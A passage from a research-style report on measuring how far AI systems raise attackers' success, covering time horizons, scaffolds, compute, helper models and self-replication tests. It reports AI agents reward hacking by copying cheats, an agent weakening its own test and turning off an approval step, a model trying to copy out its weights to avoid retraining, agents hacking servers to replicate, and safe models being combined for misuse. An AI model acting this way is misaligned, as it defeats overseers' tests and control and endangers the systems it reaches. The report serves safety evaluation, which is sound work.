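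But partial credit can exaggerate uplift. If the last stage is beyond anyone the attacker could recruit, the agent's success on the first nine adds nothing to the chance of finishing. Uplift depends on whether people can do the stages at which the agent fails. Evaluators could test people on those stages alone, which would be much cheaper than a trial of the whole task. They would still need Vaccaro and colleagues' three conditions to learn how well the handover between agent and person works.

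In safety claims, a developer can therefore use a high end-to-end score as evidence of substantial uplift for people who would otherwise usually fail. A low score is evidence of small uplift only if the developer has also tested the model with people or can show that the agent's partial work is of little use to them.

### Hours of human work as a scale

Another way to measure autonomy is by the length of the tasks a model can finish. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates each model's time horizon, which is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Evaluators measure a task's length by how long skilled people take to do it. They run the model on the same set of tasks, estimate how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer, and find the length at which the rate reaches 50%.

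In November 2026 METR reported that time horizons on its largely software-based tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Time horizons had been about an hour in March 2025. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks with checkable answers.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* applies the method to hacking tasks, with a stricter success rate of 80%, and reports a time horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI's estimate of how long the time horizon takes to double fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then outperformed even the faster trend.

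These two models were close to the limit of what the test can measure. Only six tasks take humans eight hours or more, the longest takes 12, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, partly so that models fail often enough for it to calculate a time horizon. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, about 29 times that limit. The human times are also rough, because AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest.

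Time horizons are expressed in human hours, but they don't measure uplift. Researchers use the time people take to complete tasks as a measure of difficulty, but don't test how often those people succeed with the model's help. The people are also skilled workers, while most uplift studies are concerned with novices. A 27-hour time horizon doesn't mean that the model works for 27 hours, or that it saves a user that much time. The user may have to spend several hours writing instructions and checking the result.

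A time horizon can be combined with the lower-bound argument if the human score, H, is also known. On a task at a model's 50% horizon, AI is 50% by definition. If novices complete that task 5% of the time, their U is at least 10. If experts complete it 90% of the time, their U is at least about 0.6, which leaves open whether the model helps them at all. A longer time horizon extends the argument to more tasks, but the uplift on each one still depends on H.

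### When the person supplies only a goal

Two documented cases show how little an attacker may now need to do.

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign it had detected two months earlier and attributed to a group probably sponsored by the Chinese state. Agents running on its model Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, against about 30 targets worldwide. People chose the targets and stepped in for a few important decisions.

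The share of the work that AI does is different from an uplift ratio. If Anthropic's estimate referred to working hours, and staff time were the group's only constraint, the same staff could run five to ten times as many operations. That would raise the number of attempts, one of the four factors in the misuse models, but could leave each attempt's chance of success unchanged. A state-sponsored group may well have been able to break into these organisations without AI, so its U, measured per target, could be close to 1 while the expected harm rose several times over.

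The second case involves less capable operators. In October 2026, researchers at the security company Symantec described an agent that somebody had designed to take up to 100,000 malicious actions without human approval, from finding targets to making money from them. They captured its instructions with a honeypot, a decoy that imitated an unprotected AI service. They concluded that "an operator can hand the model a goal and let it work," according to Infosecurity Magazine. They found nothing new in the individual techniques but thought combining them in one agent lowered the skill an attacker needs.

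The honeypot did not execute the agent's tools, so the capture is evidence of what the agent's makers intended, not of how often the agent succeeds. Without a success rate, we cannot set even a lower bound on uplift. The agent's design does indicate who would pay for the computing in a real attack, which cyber range tests do not. AISI provided the computing for its tests, but this agent would run on AI services hijacked from strangers. Those victims would pay for the computing, making repeated attempts almost free for the operator.

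When a person contributes only the goal, HAI equals AI, regardless of the person's skill. An agent that succeeds 40% of the time gives a beginner with an H of 1% an uplift of 40 and a competent criminal with an H of 20% an uplift of 2, even though both now succeed equally often. The ratios differ only because the two people had different chances of succeeding without the agent. To predict harm from such an agent, it is more useful to know its success rate, who can get hold of it and how often they will run it than to know how skilled they are.

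The comparison still fits the definition of uplift, since it considers the same actor with and without the AI system. But it is hard to decide what "without" means. An uplift study would give this person a search engine and several weeks to attempt the attack. Somebody willing to provide only a goal would probably not have spent those weeks. They would more likely have given up or paid a human hacker.

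If the user would have given up without the agent, their chance of success without it is zero and the uplift ratio is infinite. If they would have hired someone just as good as the agent, the ratio is 1, and the agent helps by costing less and sparing them the need to find a willing accomplice. A trial in which novices work alone for weeks measures neither alternative.

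## Can an AI agent be the one that receives uplift?

Uplift is hard to measure for somebody who supplies only a goal, because nobody knows what that person would have done without the AI system. The difficulty disappears if the recipient of the help is itself an AI agent. Testers can run the same agent on the same task with and without some aid, then divide the scores:

U(agent) = agent's score with the aid / agent's score without it

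An agent is also more convenient to test than a person. Human studies need two groups because a person who has attempted a task once can't unlearn it. Testers can reset an agent, so they can run the same one in both conditions and repeat each condition hundreds of times.

The aid might be a better scaffold, a new tool, a larger computing budget or a second AI system. Strictly, only the second AI system provides uplift, since the other aids aren't AI systems. But the effect of the others is calculated the same way, and researchers already call it uplift. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports "uplift multipliers" for models that get several attempts at a problem, in experiments without human participants.

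### Why testers add tools and computing time

Testing a model without a scaffold shows little about what an attacker could do by connecting it to a computer and letting it run overnight. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) therefore calls for tests with scaffolding and extra computation, so that they cover the systems people are likely to build with the model. It also acknowledges that others may put much more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than Google puts into assessing the risk. Vaccaro and colleagues give similar advice for studies with people, listing scaffolds and computing budgets among the factors most likely to increase uplift.

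Evaluators usually limit how long an agent can work, which keeps tests affordable and comparable. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* explains that these limits used to make little difference because agents soon got stuck anyway. Since November 2025, new models have made good use of 10 to 50 times the usual limit in hacking tests. A model can now score zero under a low limit even though it would succeed with a higher one. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model finished The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

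### What extra computing adds

In AISI's tests, models needed a budget of 50 million tokens rather than 10 million to solve about 8% of the hacking tasks. At the higher limit, the average attempt cost around $10 and the most expensive less than $60. Many criminals could therefore afford the same help.

AISI also found that success rates rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled, so the ratio depends on the starting budget. In AISI's example, a model might succeed 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. The budget doubles about 4.6 times over that range, so each doubling adds roughly 5.4 points. Doubling from 2 to 4 million tokens raises the success rate from 5% to 10.4%, a ratio of 2.1, while doubling from 25 to 50 million raises it from 24.6% to 30%, a ratio of 1.2.

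Time horizons also depend on the token budget. AISI reports that one recent model's 80% time horizon on hacking tasks rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours when its budget increased from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so the past year's upward trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, also studied what happens when a model can submit more than one answer. They ran six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 in a single scaffold, and compared each model's first answer with the best one it submitted in the same run. These are the averages:

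| Benchmark | Subject | Points gained | Uplift multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 17.3 | 1.71 |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 14.2 | 1.40 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 14.4 | 1.27 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | 10.4 | 1.19 |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 6.4 | 1.11 |

Models gained almost the same number of points on HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro. The multiplier is higher for HealthBench because the models started from a lower score there.

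In half of the runs, the system told the models how good each answer was, and in the rest it told them only that it had saved the answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, the multiplier was 2.03 with feedback and 1.39 without. Even the lower figure overstates the practical benefit, because a correct answer anywhere among the submissions earned credit, while a real user would have to work out which one was correct.

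Hackers often get this feedback automatically, because an exploit either works or doesn't. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) gives this as one reason attackers could keep improving a hacking agent. Using the equivalent of eight hours on one advanced AI chip and no outside assistance, the researchers raised an agent's score on a set of hacking puzzles by more than 40% over its starting level. They argue that evaluators should assess what an attacker could achieve with a given amount of computing power, including by modifying the agent.

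### What a different scaffold adds

*Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) collects cases in which the same model did much better in one scaffold, or harness, than in another. Claude Opus 4.5 completed one of 50 mobile app development tasks (2%) in a scaffold called OpenCode and six (12%) in one called Cursor. That is a ratio of 6, but one more success in OpenCode would have halved it, and the two setups may have used different amounts of computing. In a more controlled comparison on 169 programming tasks, a package of scaffold changes raised the number solved from 43 to 72, a ratio of 1.7.

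Public leaderboards show a similar spread. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) examined models that appear on a programming leaderboard with more than one scaffold. The median gap between a model's best and worst scores was 15.6 percentage points. When teams resubmitted the same model in the same scaffold, the median gap was 5.4 points, so chance and minor updates probably don't explain all of the larger gap. But leaderboard comparisons are not experiments, and the teams with better scaffolds may also have put more work into their entries.

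*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports an experiment that varied only GPT-4o's scaffold. The score on 15 customer-service tasks changed by up to 0.267, or four tasks. Running each task only once added noise of about 0.133, or two tasks, so the experiment was too small to measure the effect precisely.

Changing the scaffold can also change which model looks best. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how consistently different scaffolds rank the same models, with higher values meaning closer agreement. Agreement was 0.85 on a benchmark that tests reproducing scientific results but only 0.15 on one that tests using websites, although both estimates are uncertain. A company that tested its model in a single scaffold on the website benchmark could easily conclude that a rival's model was more capable when another scaffold would have reversed the order.

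Scaffolds affect how a model approaches a problem, so they don't simply add a fixed amount to every model's score. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) compared two scaffolds running Claude Opus 4.6 on the benchmark about reproducing scientific results. The model took 3% of its answers from looking at a figure in one scaffold and 31% in the other. The paper concludes that the effects of model and scaffold are "not cleanly separable".

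A score that indicates danger therefore applies to a model in a particular scaffold with a particular budget. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* recommends trying several scaffolds when evaluating a model, and treating the scaffold as part of the system when evaluating a finished product. For safety, the model's highest score across scaffolds seems more relevant than its average, because an attacker can choose the scaffold that works best.

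### When one AI system helps another

A second AI system is the aid that fits the definition of uplift most closely. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, showed early on how large the effect could be. They asked models to write working programs with deliberate security flaws. Claude 3 Opus, then one of the most capable models, refused and scored zero. Weaker models usually complied but often couldn't write a program that worked. This is how four of the weaker models did alone, using the better of two single-model methods, and in combination with Claude 3 Opus:

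| Weaker model | Alone | With Claude 3 Opus | Points gained | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 4.0% | 4.0 | undefined |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.3% | 42.7% | 39.4 | 12.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 49.7% | 25.4 | 2.0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 31.3% | 6.0 | 1.2 |

The helper was the same in every row, yet the ratio ranges from 1.2 to undefined. The row with the undefined ratio has the smallest gain in points, but Vaccaro and colleagues would flag that ratio for the highest level of scrutiny in a human study. GPT-4 graded the programs, and another AI model wrote the test questions, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the size of the largest gains.

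Jones and colleagues conclude that testing models one at a time is inadequate. A model that passes safety tests may still make another model more dangerous, and a weak model that was safe when released may become dangerous when someone else releases a model that is better at helping it.

*Divide, Consult, Conquer* (Russinovich, Bullwinkel et al., 2026) tested the idea again with current models and a stricter baseline. The recipients were four fairly small models with their safeguards removed, and the helpers were commercial models that refuse many harmful requests. The researchers also ran each recipient in the full scaffold without a helper, to avoid crediting the helper with gains from the scaffold.

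In biology, the researchers scored answers about steps in a hypothetical attack against an expert's 100-point marking scheme. Gemma-4-31B, an open model, averaged 62.3 by itself, 75.3 in the scaffold, and 83.1 in the scaffold with GPT-5.5 as a helper. The score ratio is 1.21 for adding the scaffold, 1.10 for then adding the helper, and 1.33 for both together. GPT-5.5 blocked the same requests when the researchers made them directly, so it scored about zero. The scaffold gave Gemma information from the marking scheme, which may explain part of the gain from 62.3 to 75.3. An AI model marked the answers, and the researchers caution that a higher score may not mean greater ability in the real world.

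The hacking tasks were ones that the stronger model could solve but refused to, and that the weaker agent had failed in up to three attempts. On tasks from the Cybench benchmark, Gemma-4-31B then solved 8 of 14 with GPT-5.5's help, while the smaller Gemma-4-12B solved 2 of 21. On BountyBench, Gemma-4-31B solved 3 of 9, while Muse-Glimmer-30B, which is about the same size, solved none of 22.

Russinovich and colleagues call the share of these tasks that an agent solves with help its "capability uplift" and also label it U. Their U is not a ratio of two scores, which would be undefined because every selected task has a starting score of zero.

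Selecting tasks the agent has failed also makes lucky successes look like the effect of help. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of solving a task on each attempt. It will fail three times in a row 51% of the time, and the task would then be selected. Given three more attempts with a useless helper, it would solve the task 49% of the time. Giving the agent more unaided attempts at the same tasks would show how much of the gain is luck.

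The gain is smaller across the whole benchmark. Gemma-4-31B solved 14 of the 43 BountyBench tasks without a helper. If it kept all of those and added the three it solved with GPT-5.5, its total would be 17, or 1.2 times as many. A third model, Qwen3.6-27B, also solved 14 alone but gained nothing from GPT-5.5. Like the novices in human uplift studies, agents differ in how well they use help, and their unaided scores don't reliably predict this.

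### When two aids work together

An attacker could combine a better scaffold with a helper model. In this invented example, an agent attempts the same task under all four conditions:

| | Basic scaffold | Better scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| No helper | 10% | 30% |
| With helper | 20% | 60% |

The better scaffold triples the success rate with or without a helper, and the helper doubles it with either scaffold. Together they multiply it by 3 × 2 = 6, from 10% to 60%, so the two aids don't interact when their effects are measured as ratios.

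In percentage points, the scaffold and the helper interact strongly. The scaffold alone adds 20 points and the helper alone adds 10, so addition would predict a gain of 30 points and a success rate of 40%. The actual gain is 50 points, which brings the success rate to 60%. The interaction is weaker when measured in odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The scaffold multiplies the odds by 3.9 and the helper by 2.25, which together predict a success rate of about 49%.

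All of these calculations are correct. Two aids interact if their joint effect differs from what some rule predicts, and the choice of scale determines the rule. So the claim that two AI systems are "more than the sum of their parts" means little unless we know how the parts were measured.

Percentage points are more useful than ratios for estimating harm because they convert directly into a number of successful attacks. In 1,000 attempts, the helper adds 100 successes for attackers with the basic scaffold and 300 for attackers with the better one, although the ratio is 2 in both cases. A developer that tested its model only as a helper to a basic agent would find a third of the additional successes that a better-equipped attacker could get.

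If this agent had started at 20%, multiplying by 6 would give an impossible 120%. The same aids must therefore produce smaller ratios for a stronger agent, even if they are just as well designed.

Experimenters need all four conditions to find out how two aids combine. Russinovich and colleagues' biology test has only three. It never tested the helper outside the scaffold, so it can't show whether the helper's 7.8-point effect would have been larger or smaller there. *Coding Agents Have Converged* added a fixed effect for each model to a fixed effect for each scaffold, and the sums matched the leaderboard scores almost perfectly. But the calculation had 16 adjustable numbers to match only 20 scores, so the close fit is weak evidence that the effects add up.

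### Who should answer for the combination?

In the invented example, the two aids together add 50 points. If the scaffold comes first, it accounts for 20 points and the helper for 30. If the helper comes first, it accounts for 10 and the scaffold for 40. Averaging over the two orders gives 30 points to the scaffold and 20 to the helper. Game theorists call these averages Shapley values.

These shares divide a gain consistently but are a poor way to assign responsibility, because they would be the same whether the helper's developer had ignored obvious warnings or could never have foreseen the combination. Responsibility depends more on what each party could control and reasonably expect.

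The developer controls the model's training and safeguards and can expect other people to build scaffolds for it, so it seems fair to hold the developer responsible for testing the model in good scaffolds with large budgets. A company that sells a finished agent also controls what the agent may do without approval and which files and networks it can reach. That company should be responsible for the combination it sells, even if it bought the model from someone else. A person who deliberately assembles an attack is still responsible for it.

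Combinations of models from different companies are harder to police. The helper's developer sees only the requests sent to its own model, while the recipient may be running on an attacker's computer, where the developer can't see the harmful goal. Russinovich and colleagues suggest that providers monitor a user's requests together instead of one at a time. They acknowledge that attackers could respond by spreading requests across accounts and companies, and that legitimate users' long technical projects can look similar to attacks.

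Investigators also need to know which scaffold an agent was running in when it caused harm, because some agents can now edit their own tools and settings. Gertler and colleagues describe an agent that first weakens a test of its work, then gives a new tool permission to change files, and finally turns off the approval step for that tool. The scaffold at the end of such a run is different from the one the company tested. Gertler and colleagues propose a standard record of the model, the scaffold and any important changes during a run, stored where the agent can't alter it.

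The EU's AI Act requires technical documentation and automatic logs for systems it classes as high-risk. Colorado, South Korea and California have their own documentation or transparency rules, which cover different systems and companies. None of these laws sets out a common way to document a scaffold that changes independently of the model.

### Aids that change what an agent tends to do

Scaffolds and computing budgets can affect an agent's propensity as well as its ability. After its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of how often they attack the surrounding computer systems during a hacking evaluation. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the models ran in ChatGPT's scaffold, with its standard instructions, instead of the research setup. OpenAI also found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the unauthorised activity behind the break-in.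 The computing that helps an agent solve hard problems may therefore also give it more chances to take unauthorised actions.

One agent can influence another in the same way. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on cheating, with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade special tricks to pass the tests and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete as specified. An agent cheated if it passed the faulty test anyway, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

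When working alone, 7% of agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna cheated. Vaid then placed agents in teams whose members could read one another's earlier work, labeled to show whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The effect varied by model. After seeing one accepted cheat, 86% of GPT-4.1 agents cheated, up from 9%, as did 58% of GPT-5.6 Terra agents, up from 17%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test every time. Vaid notes that another 2026 study found an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking may depend on the setting.

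Agents that see a teammate's cheat also learn a method that works, so the increase could partly reflect greater ability. Two of Vaid's comparisons point to a greater propensity to cheat. In one, no agent saw a cheat, but some read a sentence saying that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. The sentence contained no method, yet 30 of the 68 agents that read it cheated, compared with 4 of the 68 that didn't.

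The other comparison kept the method the same and changed whether the cheat appeared to be approved. All the agents saw the same cheat, but some also read in the record that an audit had reversed its acceptance and penalised the agent responsible. This cut the cheating rate from 96% to 68%. Both groups had the same code to copy, so the difference must come from willingness. But most agents who read about the audit still copied the cheat, which fits with the method mattering too.

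Catching a cheat did not fully stop cheating from spreading. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the rejected work also cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came before the system accepted the cheat. After one warning, 20% of agents cheated if the teammate's cheat carried no label, but 82% did if the system had accepted it.

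Vaid also planted one cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where every agent could see the work of six neighbours. Three rounds after the first exposure, 30% of agents were cheating in networks without warnings and 12% in networks with them. When the agents moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 cheated. So how far cheating spreads may depend heavily on the task, and every task in the study was a programming problem with one faulty test.

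The underlying models didn't change during these experiments, so testing an agent alone can greatly underestimate its propensity in a team. In a similar case outside the laboratory, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists agents "adopting goals from one another" among the causes of the break-in.

### From an aid's effect to expected harm

When a second AI system raises an agent's success rate at a harmful task, the gain has the form of uplift, because the same recipient attempts the same task with and without help. The ratio of the two success rates is also much easier to measure than human uplift. But it only measures what the second system adds, and developers need to know more than that to predict harm.

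An uplift ratio alone doesn't show how capable the agent was before it received the aid. A ratio of 6 could mean the success rate rose from 10% to 60% or from 0.01% to 0.06%. Releasing a new scaffold may add nothing if every likely attacker already has an equally good one, even though tests comparing it with a model that has no scaffold would show a large gain.

Another is how often the agent will attempt the harmful act. In the earlier worked example, agents that nobody had asked to do harm made 10 harmful attempts a year and succeeded 20% of the time, causing $10m of damage a year in total. Suppose a new scaffold doubled their success rate to 40% but reduced their propensity 100-fold, as OpenAI's product scaffold could in its test. Expected harm would fall to $200,000 a year, although the ratio of success rates on a hacking benchmark would be 2. A criminal who could copy the scaffold's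 tools and leave out its restrictions would get the doubled success rate without the lower propensity.

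## What do self-replication tests measure, and against what baseline?

In the harm calculations so far, people decide how many times an agent runs. An agent capable of autonomous replication could raise that number by setting up copies of itself and keeping them running without human help. Evaluators have tested for this ability since 2023, partly because a copy on somebody else's computer would keep running after the developer shut down the original.

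To replicate, an agent has to rent computers or break into them. It then has to get its model weights, the large files of numbers that a model learns in training, and start them on the new machine together with its scaffold. The copy has to keep running despite crashes, unpaid bills and people trying to remove it.

Researchers disagree about which of these abilities to require. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) counts any complete, working replica that an agent deploys on other machines without human supervision. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, use a stricter standard, "autonomous replication and adaptation". Their agent must also make money, buy computing power with it, improve itself and change its approach when a strategy fails. But it doesn't have to steal its own weights, because they wanted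 the standard to stay useful if the weights had already leaked.

### From separate tasks to RepliBench

In 2023, Kinniment and colleagues on the evaluations team that later became METR gave 12 tasks to four agents running on GPT-4 and an early version of Claude. The tasks ranged from finding a password in a file system to obtaining a volunteer's university login with a deceptive email. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. In one run, the agent researched someone else with the volunteer's name.

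The researchers deliberately chose tasks easier than replicating in the real world. An agent that failed most of them was therefore very unlikely to be able to replicate, but passing them all did not show that an agent could.

RepliBench, which AISI published in 2025, breaks self-replication into smaller tasks. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) counts 86 of them in 20 families. They cover obtaining model weights, obtaining computing power, replicating onto it and persisting there. Examples include buying computing time from a cloud provider and passing the identity checks that financial services require.

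AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the 20 families. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models had exceeded 60% by summer 2025. Models did best at obtaining money and computing power and worst at the later stages, replicating onto new machines and staying there. AISI concluded that the models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions. These scores are a poor guide to what current models can do because they predate the models that completed AISI's hardest cyber range in 2026.

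Scores on separate tasks also overstate how often an agent would complete the whole sequence. If an agent passed each of four independent stages 60% of the time, it would complete all four only 13% of the time. The scoring rule can inflate results too. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families when evaluators counted one success in ten attempts as a pass.

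### Had models already replicated?

Before AISI published RepliBench, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that AI systems had crossed the "self-replicating red line". They gave two openly available models a scaffold and told them to copy themselves. BGR's *AI can now replicate itself* reports that in ten trials, Meta's model produced a working copy 50% of the time and Alibaba's 90%. With so few trials, the true rates could be from 19% to 81% for Meta's model and from 56% to nearly 100% for Alibaba's.

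An online critique, *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line*, accepts that the agents copied their weights and scaffold and adapted to errors, but argues that they did not meet METR's standard for autonomous replication and adaptation.

Both sides can be right, because they mean different things by replication. The Fudan experiments showed that a model could copy and start itself on machines it could already use. This is only one component of replication, and a fairly ordinary one, since a short script can copy files and start a program. The agents did not have to earn money, find their own computer or keep a copy running against opposition. Their ability to fix unexpected errors is more interesting than the copying, because a fixed script would have stopped at the first one.

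### Tests of the whole sequence

Air and colleagues, who work at the nonprofit Palisade Research, combined hacking and copying in a single test. An agent had to break into a server, copy a model and scaffold onto it, and get the copy to answer questions. The success rate depends on whether it includes the runs in which the agent refused to take part:

| Model running the agent | Successes, excluding refusals | Successes in all runs |
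|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 2 of 36 (6%) | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (73%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0 of 47 | 0 of 50 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |

The figures without refusals are better evidence of ability, particularly for the Qwen models, whose weights anyone can download and retrain to stop refusing.

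Only the Qwen models copied themselves. The Claude and GPT agents had no access to their own weights, so they installed a copy of Qwen3.5-122B instead. Claude Opus 4.6's 81% success rate is therefore for installing a weaker model. If that copy attacked another server, it would have only Qwen's abilities.

The researchers also tested whether copies could make further copies. Working copies of Qwen3.5-122B succeeded 9% of the time against a second server, and the next generation succeeded 6% of the time against a third. Each server had a different flaw, so the decline may be due to the targets rather than to worse copies. Runs rarely failed because the agent couldn't break in. On the second server, it gained full control in 107 of 114 runs but produced a working copy in only 10. If each copy had a single attempt, the chance of completing all three replications would be about 1 in 930. Qwen3.6-27B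 did complete such a chain on rented machines on three continents, in 2 hours and 41 minutes. This shows that a chain is possible, but not how often one would succeed.

The test servers were easy targets. Each had a single simple flaw and no defences, and stored login details where real applications rarely keep them. The agent also knew which server to attack. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* quotes Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, comparing such environments to "soft jelly". Qwen3.5-122B's weights alone take up about 119 gigabytes, and Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* cites experts who said that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would probably attract attention.

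In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) let an agent choose its own targets. The agent was a worm, malicious software that copies itself from one machine to the next, and it ran on an openly available model small enough for a single graphics processor. They released it 15 times on an isolated network of 33 machines, each with common security flaws, and let it work for seven days. On average it copied itself to 20.4 machines, or 62% of the network, and its longest chain of copies was seven generations.

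Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, puts the success rate of the worm's full attack at about 37%. A worm can still spread at that rate because it keeps attacking and each new copy can attack too.

### Anthropic's October study

Anthropic's *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, published on 12 October 2026, concerns cheap household devices, such as Android television boxes, which manufacturers often secure badly. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that models with under 30 billion parameters could carry out the individual steps but struggled to complete the full sequence. The openly available GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed it, but in simplified tests that left out some security steps. Anthropic forecast that small models would be able to replicate autonomously by the end of 2026 if they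 kept improving at their historical rate.

Ravid Shwartz Ziv, a researcher at Meta, objected that Anthropic's study had not shown AI worms spreading in the real world, because its evidence came from two separate experiments. In one, a model ran across 15 television boxes at 0.39 tokens per second. In the other, an agent spread through a simulated network with deliberately unprotected entry points, but the capable model directing it ran on separate servers. Townhall's *Anthropic Says AI Models May Soon Replicate Across Household Devices* (2026) reproduces his criticism, and the Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) records the same objection.

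The objection is strong on autonomy. If every copy depends on a model running on one company's servers, shutting down that model stops them all. Guan and colleagues' worm did not have this weakness, because its copies on weaker devices sent their queries to other captured machines. Speed is also a problem. At 0.39 tokens per second, the television boxes would produce about 34,000 tokens a day, while GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's hardest range used 73.1 million, although that total includes text the model read. These limits don't refute Anthropic's forecast, which is about what small models will soon be able to do, but testing it still requires an experiment that combines the two halves.

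Some agents could replicate without copying model weights. *Personality Self-Replicators* describes agents that consist of a few text files and an open-source scaffold, and use whichever model is available. Copying those files is far easier than copying a model's weights. Such an agent would count as replicating under only some definitions, and it would need continued access to somebody else's model.

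### Able to replicate, or inclined to?

In nearly all of these experiments, researchers told the agent to replicate or to do something that amounted to it. Kinniment and colleagues also overrode refusals, replacing a sentence such as "I cannot complete this task" with a promise to make a plan, because they wanted to measure ability rather than inclination. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* similarly cautions that a perfect RepliBench score would not mean a model would attempt replication spontaneously. These tests therefore can't be used to estimate how likely an agent is to initiate harm.

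A few tests try to measure propensity. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) argues that a high success rate at replication is not the same as a high risk of it. Its researchers gave more than 20 agents realistic jobs under operational pressure and measured how often and how severely replication got out of control. According to Air and colleagues, over half of the models attempted to replicate. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, agents in one test must keep a service's workload balanced, and in another an automated process keeps shutting services down.

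An agent that makes copies in a self-replication test may just be doing its job, because administrators often start extra copies of a busy service to keep it running. The worrying behaviour is making more copies than the job needs or making them after being told not to.

Other experiments have produced attempts under unusual conditions. Air and colleagues cite one in which researchers first trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then tried to copy its own weights out in 35–80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition. Its propensity to replicate can therefore vary at least 70-fold with the circumstances, so a single rate can't describe it.

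Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that at the end of 2025, AISI said there was "not yet evidence" of models trying to replicate spontaneously. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* reports that in a 2026 Anthropic experiment, Claude agents with conflicting tasks deployed self-copying programs against one another. Those programs were ordinary malware, not copies of Claude.

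### Ordinary malware as a baseline

The baseline for harm from self-spreading software is well above zero, because software was spreading itself without human direction long before modern AI. Forrester's *Autonomous Malware Is No Longer Theoretical* cites the Morris worm, which caused widespread disruption on the internet in 1988. Guan and colleagues cite two worms from 2017: WannaCry, which encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days, and NotPetya, which caused over $10 billion in damage.

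An AI agent gives a worm the ability to adapt. Conventional worms carry a fixed set of attacks, so defenders can stop them by repairing the flaws those attacks use. Guan and colleagues' worm examined each machine, devised an attack for it, and could try another if that failed. It also used public security notices to exploit three flaws disclosed after its model's training had ended. Closing one route into a machine would not stop it, although closing every route would protect the machine from any worm.

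An AI worm has more ways to break into computers than a conventional worm, but fewer computers can run it. A conventional worm is small and runs on almost anything, while an agent that carries its own model needs a powerful graphics processor and far more storage. Air and colleagues note that few servers on the public internet have suitable processors.

To measure the difference, researchers could release a conventional worm and an AI worm on copies of the same network, then divide the number of machines the AI worm infects by the number the conventional worm infects. But this ratio would depend on which attacks they gave the conventional worm. If none of the attacks worked, it would infect nothing, and the ratio would be undefined. If its makers knew the network in advance and equipped it for every machine, it might do as well as the AI worm. The fairest comparison would use a network that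 neither worm's makers had seen and let human programmers update the conventional worm during the test, since real criminals update theirs.

Comparing the worm with conventional malware makes sense when a person releases it, since that person could have used the malware instead. When an agent starts copying itself without being asked, the baseline is zero, as it is for other harm that agents initiate.

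### Growth or extinction

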